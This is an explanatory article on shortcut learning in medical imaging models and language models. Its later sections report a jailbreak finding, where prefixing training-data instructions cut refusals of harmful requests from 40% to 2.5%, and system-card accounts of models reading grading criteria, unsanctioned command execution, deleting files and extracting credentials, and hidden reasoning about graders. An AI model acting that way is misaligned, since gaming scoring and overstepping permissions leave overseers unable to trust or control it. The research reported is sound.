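In 2020, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and many researchers took all their positive scans from one collection and all their negative ones from another. Any difference between the two collections then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this by combining 408 positive X-rays, gathered online and from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, expecting more similar sources to leave fewer shortcuts.

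DeGrave's team trained their own networks instead of testing the published ones. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers were sharing instructions for building their models rather than the models themselves.

The networks had average AUCs of 0.995 and 0.992 on held-back scans from the dataset they were trained on, but DeGrave and colleagues report averages of 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. They describe this as a loss of half the predictive performance, which is about right when measured from 0.5, the score for guessing. The Spanish dataset did not help. Performance also dropped for simpler models, and for networks tested only against positive scans on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

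To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted side markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. They also trained a pair of networks to redraw negative scans as positive ones and the reverse. The networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as real disease would, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. The detectors usually assigned the redrawn scans to the opposite class. This shows that the redrawing changed features the detectors relied on, but not how much they relied on medical ones.

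Editing one feature at a time gave a clearer answer. When the researchers put the side marker from a positive scan onto a negative one, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The opposite swap lowered the positive scan's probability from above 99.99% to about 99%. Both changes were large on the log-odds scale, and hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as much effect. Moving the shoulders on a negative scan to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive collection, also raised the probability, but it stayed below 1%.

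The failed outside test came first, inspection then suggested an explanation, and the edits confirmed that the markers and shoulders mattered. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a detector that relies on a shortcut can still pass an outside test. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on outside data with an AUC of at least 0.949. If more men than women test positive in both the training data and the outside data, a detector can score better on both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from cues like sex.

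Other COVID-19 detectors had mixed results. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) tested nine identical networks on scans from the United States, China, Iran and Russia, and all fell to an AUC of about 0.5 on data from a source they had not trained on. But *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes an X-ray model that scored 0.82 on later patients from its own source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets.

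Data quality may explain some of this difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called "detectives", that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate positive scans from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets that medical professionals curated. This is some evidence against Caruana's claim that every dataset has flaws, although a detective trained to detect sharpness would miss a side marker.

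### Ink, rulers and chest drains

Dermatologists often circle a suspicious mole with purple surgical ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, suspected that the ink could mislead a melanoma detector already on the market. They compared its answers on images of the same lesions with and without ink. Of 107 harmless moles, the network flagged 17 without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out, the network flagged only three.

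The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, because most melanomas still scored higher than most moles. The ink had raised the scores of many harmless moles above the fixed threshold for an alarm. Researchers found this rule by suspecting it and testing for it directly. Heatmaps later supported the conclusion that the ink was responsible.

The evidence about rulers is weaker, although the story has become one of the most repeated about medical AI. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a 2018 commentary, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues briefly mention that their network seemed more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, since doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. They report neither the size of the effect nor a test with the rulers removed.

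Chest drains cause a similar problem in X-rays. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors let the air out through a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who is already being treated. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues had a radiologist mark which of the NIH X-rays contained a drain. A network with an overall AUC of 0.87 scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one, where the patient still needs a diagnosis.

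A radiologist found this rule from knowledge of the images, not by inspecting the network or seeing it fail an outside test. Scoring the groups separately supported the finding, but the scores alone don't prove that the network relied on the tube, because a lung collapse that doctors leave undrained may be smaller and harder to see. In a 2026 experiment, researchers tried to remove the rule from a network.

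As with the asthma rule in the pneumonia records, the treatment left a trace in the data. Zech and colleagues had already pointed out that such cues "may exist everywhere", so a model that uses them could pass tests at other hospitals but still be of little use in an emergency department.

### Text in the corners

PubMedCLIP, the medical version of CLIP mentioned earlier, was trained on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to recreate the situation from early in the pandemic. They took 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays from a mixed collection on GitHub, added 2,597 negative ones from NIH, and trained a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations.

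The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive scans and its accuracy on negative scans, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub scans alone. It wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative GitHub scans (40%) but got every NIH scan right. Because NIH supplied 45 of the 70 negative test scans, the overall false positive rate was only 14%. The 40% is a rough figure because the sample is so small, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

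With BiLRP, Kauffmann and colleagues traced the similarity between positive scans to the text printed on them. The classifier inherits this weakness, because one can write its output as

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + θ

where k(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the new scan and training scan i, and αᵢ and θ are numbers set in training. Heatmaps for the classifier itself also highlighted the text. On negative scans the evidence was mostly in the upper right corner, where NIH's scans have their markings. GitHub's negative scans lack these, which would explain why the classifier so often took them for positive.

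Unlike the comparison by source, BiLRP did not need records of where each scan came from, so a hospital without such records could still have noticed the text. But Kauffmann and colleagues knew the sources and had deliberately combined them in a way that had caused trouble before, so the study did not test whether inspection would reveal a problem nobody expected. The evidence that the model relied on the text comes from the heatmaps and the pattern of errors. Erasing the text from the X-rays would have been a stronger test. The team did the reverse with the truck pictures, pasting a logo onto them.

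In October 2026, Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for the part of a network that responds to such text. They studied a vision transformer that cuts each image into 196 patches and passes information between them through units called attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight, and the weights add up to 1. One of the network's 144 heads stood out. On the first X-ray they examined, it put a weight of 0.346, 68 times the average, on one patch in a corner with printed text. In 123 of 200 COVID-19 images, this head gave the top left corner more than twice the attention it gave the lungs.

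When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic surrounding texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the other 77. The head clearly responds to something in that corner, but it cannot have learned that the text predicts disease, because this network was trained only on ImageNet, not on X-rays. It is more likely a general detector of small, high-contrast details.

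Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the head in a network that had been trained further on chest X-rays. The answer changed for 4.9% of the images with the corner pattern and 5.2% of those without it. When they switched off two more heads as well, these figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%. The researchers conclude that the network also stores the information about the text elsewhere, so testing its answers cannot reveal the danger. The result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text. They could have compared the classifier's diagnoses before and after painting over the text, but they report only that edit's effect on attention. The study found a head that responds to annotations, but it did not confirm a hidden rule.

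### Pathology slides and silent recordings

Pathology models have the same problem as Zech's pneumonia detector. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue before scanning them, and the colours and scanners vary between hospitals. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) found that networks could identify which hospital had supplied a cancer slide, even after software had standardised the colours. They recommend using each hospital's slides for either training or testing, but not both.

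Newer models learn from very large numbers of slides, but that has not solved the problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined which images ten such models represent as similar. For each model they calculated a ratio:

(similar images with the same tissue type but from another hospital) / (similar images from the same hospital but with another tissue type)

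Only one of the ten models scored above 1, and only slightly. In the other nine, the hospital shaped these similarities at least as much as the biology did. This makes shortcuts easy to learn, but a diagnostic tool built on such a model will rely on hospital differences only if the hospital also predicts the label in the tool's training data.

Speech recordings carry traces of the room and the microphone. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* reported nearly perfect detection in one well-known dataset using only the silent parts of the recordings. In *All I Hear is Noise?* (September 2026), Jouaiti and Ma checked five other datasets. They used software to remove the speech, joined the remaining audio and trained a classifier on it. The table shows the weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, with features from wav2vec 2.0, a network trained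 on speech.

| Dataset | Speakers | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 15 | dysarthria (a disorder of speech muscle control) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 275 | depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | 128 | where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| NeuroVoz | 112 | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | 37 | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |

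Silence was as informative as speech in three datasets but not in the two on Parkinson's disease. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so its result shows that the recording site can be identified from background sound, but not that a diagnosis depends on it. The depression scores are also less striking than they look, because about 76% of the participants are not depressed and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.66.

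TORGO gives the clearest sign of trouble, but it has only 15 speakers, so the test group was about three people. Jouaiti and Ma also used Shapley values, an attribution method, on this dataset, and the results pointed to loudness as a cue. The model still scored 0.92 on silence after they equalised the volume of the recordings, so loudness was not the only cue. Here, too, they began with a suspicion and tested it by removing part of the input. They acknowledge that they did not identify the exact source of the cues.

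### Shortcut or discovery?

A cue that doctors don't recognise may still be medically useful, and they could learn something new from it. For example, dysarthria can affect breathing, and Jouaiti and Ma's test counts a breath between two words as silence, so a good score on silence could partly reflect the disorder.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists cannot see race in these images. The team tested several possible explanations, such as body mass index and the diseases present, but none predicted race nearly as well. Because these networks were trained to predict race, the result shows that a network trained to find disease could use race as a shortcut, but not that any particular one does.

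In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, with AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Eating beans is not thought to change how a knee looks on an X-ray, so the networks were probably detecting the clinic, the X-ray machine or facts about the patient that correlate with diet.

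In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the severity of knee pain from X-rays. Black patients report more knee pain than others, and the grades that radiologists give for joint damage explain only 9% of this difference. The network's predictions explained 43%. Pierson and colleagues suggest that the network detected painful damage that the standard grades overlook. If so, the finding could change who gets treatment. But networks can also detect race from X-rays, so someone has to rule out that this one predicted more pain for Black patients simply because it had detected their race.

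Researchers can separate these explanations by holding the suspected shortcut constant. A network that has learned only race cannot tell which of two Black patients is in more pain. Comparing a patient's left and right knees is a stricter test, because race, diet and clinic are the same for both. A network that predicts diet would therefore fail it. If a network gives the more painful knee the higher score, it must be using something that differs between the knees.

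Covering part of the image can also help test whether a model has made a medical discovery. Jouaiti and Ma cite a study by Haynes and colleagues in which some COVID-19 detectors did just as well with the lungs covered, which is hard to reconcile with any medical explanation. If a detector did worse with the lungs covered, the result would be less conclusive, because it might be relying on chest drains, which also lie inside the chest. A model that has made a discovery must also succeed at other hospitals, but a model that relies on sex or chest drains could do so too, since these are recognisable everywhere.

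Even a medically valid cue can be the wrong one for a network to use. A chest drain is excellent evidence of a collapsed lung, but by the time it appears on a scan, a doctor has already found the collapse. A patient's sex may affect the risk of a disease, but the doctor already knows the patient's sex and may count it twice if the network's answer, supposedly based on the lungs, also includes it.

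## What has been found in language models?

Each medical network had one task, so researchers could compare its answers with a label and investigate what those answers were based on. A language model has no single label because it answers questions about almost anything. It first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on tasks that people or software score, a stage called post-training.

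A hidden rule in a language model shows up as a feature that drives the answer despite being irrelevant to the question. Relevance depends on the question, since a feature for Bible verses is useful in a conversation about scripture but harmful in arithmetic. Researchers also have to distinguish hidden rules from errors that users had already noticed. Inspection may explain those errors, but they were visible without it.

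### Wrong answers traced to their cause

In 2024, several chatbots answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigated this mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published. The lab had already used software to describe in words what each of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons responds to. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) reports that these descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. A user can use the descriptions to see which kinds of neurons contributed to an answer and switch some of those neurons off.

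The neurons that contributed to the mistake included groups for Bible verses and for dates. When Transluce switched them off, the model answered correctly. These neurons probably caused the mistake because verses and dates look like decimals but follow a different order. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. The intervention supports this shortcut as the probable cause of the error, but the error itself was already well known.

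A reader's comment on *introducing transluce a letter from the founders* describes a similar case. The reader asked Llama how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", and it answered zero. The active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, the model answered two. This is one person's account of one question, and the reader doesn't mention suppressing other neurons for comparison.

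In a 2025 article on their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced another kind of mistake, making up facts, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. Language models often do this, and developers train them to decline to answer when they don't know. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and named none. Circuit tracing showed that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers increased the activity of the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

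This mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the familiar-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the model eventually declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the known-answer features were inactive and the model declined without intervention.

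Answering whenever a name is familiar is a shortcut. Famous people usually have well-known facts attached to them, but a model can recognise a person without having learned what that person wrote. Made-up citations were already a well-known problem, so this too is mainly an explanation of a known error, although it helps to predict where such errors will occur. The evidence comes from a handful of questions, and the researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects. Raising the "unknown name" features also did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

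The same article has an example that is closer to a hidden rule. The researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly. The circuit showed that it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written calculation changed to match it, and suppressing the features for the hint made 0.8 less likely. Testing the model only on problems without hints would not reveal this rule, and a user who had made a mistake would receive a calculation that seemed to confirm it. The researchers chose the problem because they expected this behavior, so the example does not show that tracing would have revealed it to someone who did not expect it.

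### Gender in biographies

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. They built it on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

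To find out what the classifier used, they split the activity of Pythia-70M into features with sparse autoencoders and estimated the effect of each feature on the classifier's loss:

effect = (loss with the feature set to 0) − (loss)

The autoencoders had more than half a million features, so running the model again for each one would have taken too long. The researchers instead estimated each feature's effect from the slope of the loss at ten points between the feature's normal value and zero. They selected the 67 features with the largest estimated effects and read the passages that activated each one most strongly. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote words associated with women, and switched those 55 off.

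| Classifier | Answer matches profession | Answer matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons switched off instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two figures for the original classifier imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% on female professors and male nurses. It would have scored about 99% on a test set that, like its training data, contained only the first two groups. Switching off the gender features would have lowered that score to about 92%.

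The retrained classifier did nearly as well as one trained on all four groups, even though the retraining used the same biased biographies. The researchers could not do the same by inspecting neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. They used the balanced data to help choose the 55 neurons in the table, and the result was still much worse.

The intervention confirms that the classifier relied on gender, but Marks and colleagues had planted this rule by leaving female professors and male nurses out of the training data. Although their method doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted cue in advance, the people who judged the features had designed the dataset and knew the cue. The study is good evidence that people can recognise and remove a gender shortcut, but the researchers didn't discover one that had arisen by itself.

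### Race and gender in hiring

In a later study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found a preference that nobody had planted. They asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They used real résumés from information technology and changed only the names, so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or a White candidate, or from a man or a woman. Earlier researchers had found that telling models not to discriminate removed nearly all bias in similar tests.

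Karvonen and Marks found the same with short prompts. For the four open models, whose weights are public, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points. They then kept the instructions against discrimination in every prompt but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when limited to answering "yes" or "no".

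The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men whenever a gap appeared. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but after they deleted that language, the gap remained about as large for the three commercial models. They did not find out which part of the training had produced the preference.

Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written explanations gave only reasons about skills and experience and never mentioned race or gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its explanations for those decisions didn't mention race or gender either.

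The researchers next edited the internal activity of the open models. For each layer, they averaged the activity on texts with names typical of each group and took the difference between the two averages as a direction u. (They also rescaled it, which made the edit less disruptive.) They then changed the model's activity v at every word to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average values of v · u. If those averages were 3 and 1, b would be 2, and the edit would set the value to 2 for every candidate. The model keeps the rest of its activity, but this direction no longer carries any information about the group.

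The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The researchers had calculated their directions from different texts, so this result suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and not just responding to something else about it, such as prestige. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the edit lowered Mistral Small's score by 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7.

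This case fits the definition of a hidden rule well, because the standard test did not reveal the preference and the preference would affect real applicants. Comparing pairs of résumés revealed it without looking inside the models, and changing only the name confirmed that the name affected the decisions. The internal edit added evidence about the mechanism, but only for the open models, since outsiders cannot edit the commercial ones. The size of the gap in real hiring is uncertain, because the prompts were simpler and typically included no detailed job description.

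### Answering from the sentence pattern

A model could also learn to respond to the grammar of a question and ignore its meaning. If questions about countries usually have the same pattern of adverbs, verbs and nouns, the pattern itself becomes a clue that the answer is a country. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a pattern spuriously predictive of a subject when

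P(pattern | subject) is much larger than P(pattern)

In one example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern.

They first planted such a rule by training OLMo-2 models further on facts from Wikipedia, with a single sentence pattern for each kind of fact. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the original wording and 93% when key words were replaced by their opposites. When the sentence had a pattern from another subject, the model's accuracy fell to 40%. This is not surprising, because the researchers had kept the wording vague, mentioning only some "association" between two things. Apart from the name, the pattern was one of the few clues to which fact they wanted. The model also got only 13% right when random words filled the usual pattern, so the nonsense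 question about Paris is not typical.

The evidence from models with ordinary training is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B on judging whether tweets are positive or negative, using instructions from the model's own training data. They counted an instruction as "in-domain" for a tweet if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as "cross-domain" if it had not. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, the model was right 85% of the time with in-domain instructions and 48% with cross-domain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 36%. But an instruction that fails in its original wording will often fail with a synonym too, so some gap would appear even if grammar had no special effect on the model's answers.

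By the researchers' own criteria, a model that relies on the pattern should also do well in-domain when the words no longer make sense. OLMo was right 46% of the time with opposites and 15% with random words. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on the same instructions.

Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests and measured how often it refused. They then preceded each request with an unrelated instruction taken from training data in which the model never had to refuse.

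| Instruction in front of the request | Same sentence pattern | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.0% |
| Original wording | yes | 2.5% |
| Synonyms | yes | 35.7% |
| Opposites | yes | 19.5% |
| Random words | yes | 21.5% |
| Paraphrase | no | 34.9% |

The original wording nearly eliminated refusals, a serious flaw that an ordinary safety test would miss. The version with synonyms barely lowered the refusal rate, though it should have worked almost as well if the sentence pattern were the cause, so the exact words seem to matter more. Instructions from mathematics exercises, added the same way in their original wording, made the model refuse slightly more often. The flaw is a hidden rule of some kind, but the grammatical explanation is unconfirmed, and the researchers did not look inside the model to test it.

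### Words the models never learned

Inspection has worked especially well for finding tokens that a language model has learned too little about. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model reads. A separate program, the tokenizer, fixes the list of tokens before training, often from a different sample of text, so some tokens almost never occur in the training text. A famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token. Users who type such a token may get invented facts or garbled text in reply.

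In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found these tokens by examining each model's embeddings, the table that holds a list of numbers for every token. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. Training keeps adjusting the numbers for tokens that occur in the text, but the numbers for a token that never occurs only shrink. If they shrink by one part in 100,000 per step, less than 1% of their original size remains after 500,000 steps. Tokens with unusually small numbers may therefore never have occurred in the training text.

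Some models use the same table for reading and writing, and this measure does not work for them. Land and Bartolo instead started from a few tokens known to be unused, averaged their embeddings into a reference u, and calculated how far the embedding e of every other token points away from it:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near 0 means that the token resembles the unused ones. The researchers prompted each model to repeat its most suspicious 2% of tokens, using prompts that work for normal tokens. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

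The researchers confirmed such tokens in every model they tested, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer came from the same data as the model, had only 10. OLMo v1.7, which used nearly the same list of tokens but was trained on different text, had 178. Gemma 2B, with a vocabulary of 256,000, had 3,161. In StarCoder2, a coding model, several of these tokens came from one document that repeated a very long variable name. For OLMo, the researchers could also count how often each token occurred in the training data, and the counts closely matched what the embeddings suggested.

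Here researchers found the problem by inspection and confirmed it by prompting, without having to guess the tokens first. Inspection also helped with commercial models whose weights are secret. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens that Land and Bartolo had found in open models with the same tokenizer. These tokens don't meet the definition of a hidden rule, though, because the model has learned almost nothing about them, rather than a misleading pattern.

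### What system cards report

When a laboratory releases a model, it often publishes a system card, which reports how the model behaved in tests. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had experimented with sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing as practical tools for investigating behavior. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes the first large-scale use of internal features to monitor training.

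For that monitoring, Anthropic used software to pick out features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in the scoring). The company regularly sampled the model's work during post-training and flagged samples in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged samples and discarded harmless ones, such as fiction about deception. People then read the most worrying groups.

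In one flagged episode, the model searched the computer's files and found the criteria that would decide its score. A feature that Anthropic labels "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, the model could not finish a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it found a way to run commands directly on the computer. In a third, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active while it planned this.

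Anthropic noticed these episodes by monitoring internal features, but anyone who had read the right records could also have seen the actions, including the search for the scoring criteria. The monitoring was useful because nobody can read all the records. Its list of concepts came mostly from problems that Anthropic already had in mind, so it was better suited to finding new instances of those problems than an entirely unexpected rule.

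Anthropic saw the model's most destructive actions before it looked inside the model to explain them. Early versions of Mythos Preview had deleted files without permission and searched for passwords. In one case, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active as it did so. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had some awareness of the danger, but found no clear evidence that the model knew the action was wrong.

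When Anthropic suppressed the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the model was less likely to look for the credentials, because it tried ordinary methods instead. Strengthening the feature had the same effect, because the model more often stopped and refused. An active warning feature can therefore accompany a harmful action without causing it. In other experiments, strengthening directions associated with calm made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less before acting. Strengthening directions associated with frustration or caution made such actions less common. These interventions show that internal states influence behavior, but they do not identify a specific rule that the model learned from its data.

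In June 2026, Anthropic gave a similar account of Claude Mythos 5 in its system card. Here too, tests of the model's behavior had already exposed occasional reckless or destructive actions, and inspecting the model's internals helped explain them. The analysis indicated that the model represented these actions as violations while carrying them out.

The strongest candidate for something that behavioral tests would miss is in the Mythos Preview card. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that card, the model occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its written reasoning. A model that aims to satisfy the grader could do well in tests but serve users badly, which would make this a hidden rule of the loophole kind. The internal signs show that the model represented the grader, but to confirm a rule, researchers would also need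 to show that its work gets worse when there is no grader to satisfy.

Anthropic found that post-training had strengthened some related behavior. It took records of misconduct, cut them off just before the harmful action, and had both the pretrained model and the post-trained one continue from there. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and exceeded its authority more often, but was slightly less likely to deceive or to destroy things. Anthropic traced some of the aggressive behavior to training examples that directly rewarded it. It had less success linking the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training.

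## Why do such rules turn up in so many datasets?

Anthropic traced some of Mythos Preview's aggressive behavior to training examples that rewarded it. Caruana gives a similar explanation for medical models in a 2017 slide: "The problem is in data and training signals, not learning algorithm". Other researchers place more emphasis on how networks learn, or on the fact that several rules often fit the data equally well. Training different kinds of model on the same data and checking whether they learn the same rule can help distinguish between these explanations.

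### Records of past decisions

On the pneumonia records, the rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model built from trees all associated asthma with lower risk, although these methods have little in common. Because a linear model also learned this rule, a peculiarity of neural networks cannot explain it, and Caruana is right to blame the data in this case.

Caruana wrote in 2022 that treatment effects are ubiquitous in medical data. This is likely even without a survey to confirm it, because doctors everywhere give the most treatment to the patients they think are in most danger, and researchers cannot ethically withhold treatment to measure how much risk patients face without it.

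A danger looks like a protection only if extra care prevents a large share of the deaths. Suppose that asthmatics would have a 16% risk of dying with ordinary care, compared with 11% for everyone else. Extra care would have to prevent nearly a third of their deaths before asthma looked harmless. If it prevented only a fifth, the recorded risk would be 12.8%. A doctor reading the model's curve would see that asthma raises the risk, as expected, and would probably not notice that the model underestimates the increase. Rules that reverse a danger, like the asthma rule, may therefore be easier to find than rules that only understate one.

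Merging data from several sources adds cues that have nothing to do with treatment. To re-create the early pandemic, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,992 X-rays. The 2,552 from NIH were all negative, while the 440 from GitHub included all 272 positives. A rule that labeled every NIH scan negative and every GitHub scan positive would have been right on 94% of the training images without using the lungs. Codes for missing values, like the zeros in the pneumonia data, can add more cues.

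### Chance and collection

Some cues predict the label only by chance. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 features unrelated to the label, and a researcher tests each one for a link at the 5% significance level. Such a test finds a false link 5% of the time, so about 50 of the features will appear to predict the label.

A larger dataset does not reduce the number of false alarms, because the test's false alarm rate is the same at any size. It does weaken the links that arise by chance. If half of all examples are positive and an irrelevant feature appears in n examples, the share of positives among those n will usually be within 0.98/√n of one half.

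Links that come from how people collected the data behave differently. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, describe them with a simple model. Someone gathers examples, and whenever a certain feature appears with a negative label, they discard the example with probability r. Out of 100 examples with the feature, all 50 positives survive but only 50 × (1 − r) negatives do, so the share of positives becomes

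1 / (2 − r)

If the collector discards one in ten, the share is 52.6%, however many examples they gather.

| Examples with the feature | Usual range if the link is chance | Share of positives if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 52.6% |
| 10,000 | 49.0% to 51.0% | 52.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 49.9% to 50.1% | 52.6% |

Nobody could tell this bias from chance with 100 examples, but with 10,000 it is obvious, and a model can learn it. More data from the same source therefore weakens correlations that arose by chance, but not those caused by how the data was collected.

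An ordinary test set also exposes most chance links. Of the 50 features that passed in the training data, only one or two should pass again in the same direction on fresh examples, so a model that relied on them would score badly. A link created by how the data were collected appears in the test set too, so testing doesn't expose it. Chance is mainly a problem for rare features, because the test set may contain too few examples of them to reveal the error. The drop in predicted risk above age 100 in the pneumonia model is probably a chance link that went undetected for this reason.

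### Words that give away the answer

Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should reveal the answer to a question that requires understanding a sentence, since the other words can always change the sentence's meaning. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a reviewer can write that a film was far from amazing. They therefore call every link between a single word and a label spurious.

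They looked for such links in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Each label says whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If a word carried no information, each label would go with it a third of the time. For each word, they calculated

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p̂ is the share of the word's n appearances that have a given label and p₀ is one third. There were 28,000 words, so a plain 1% test would have given about 280 false alarms. The researchers used a much stricter cut-off that should give almost none, and a very large number of words still passed. Some were obvious giveaways, such as "nobody" for contradictions. Others were as ordinary as "for", "to", "there" and "near", which have only a slight link to a label but appear very often.

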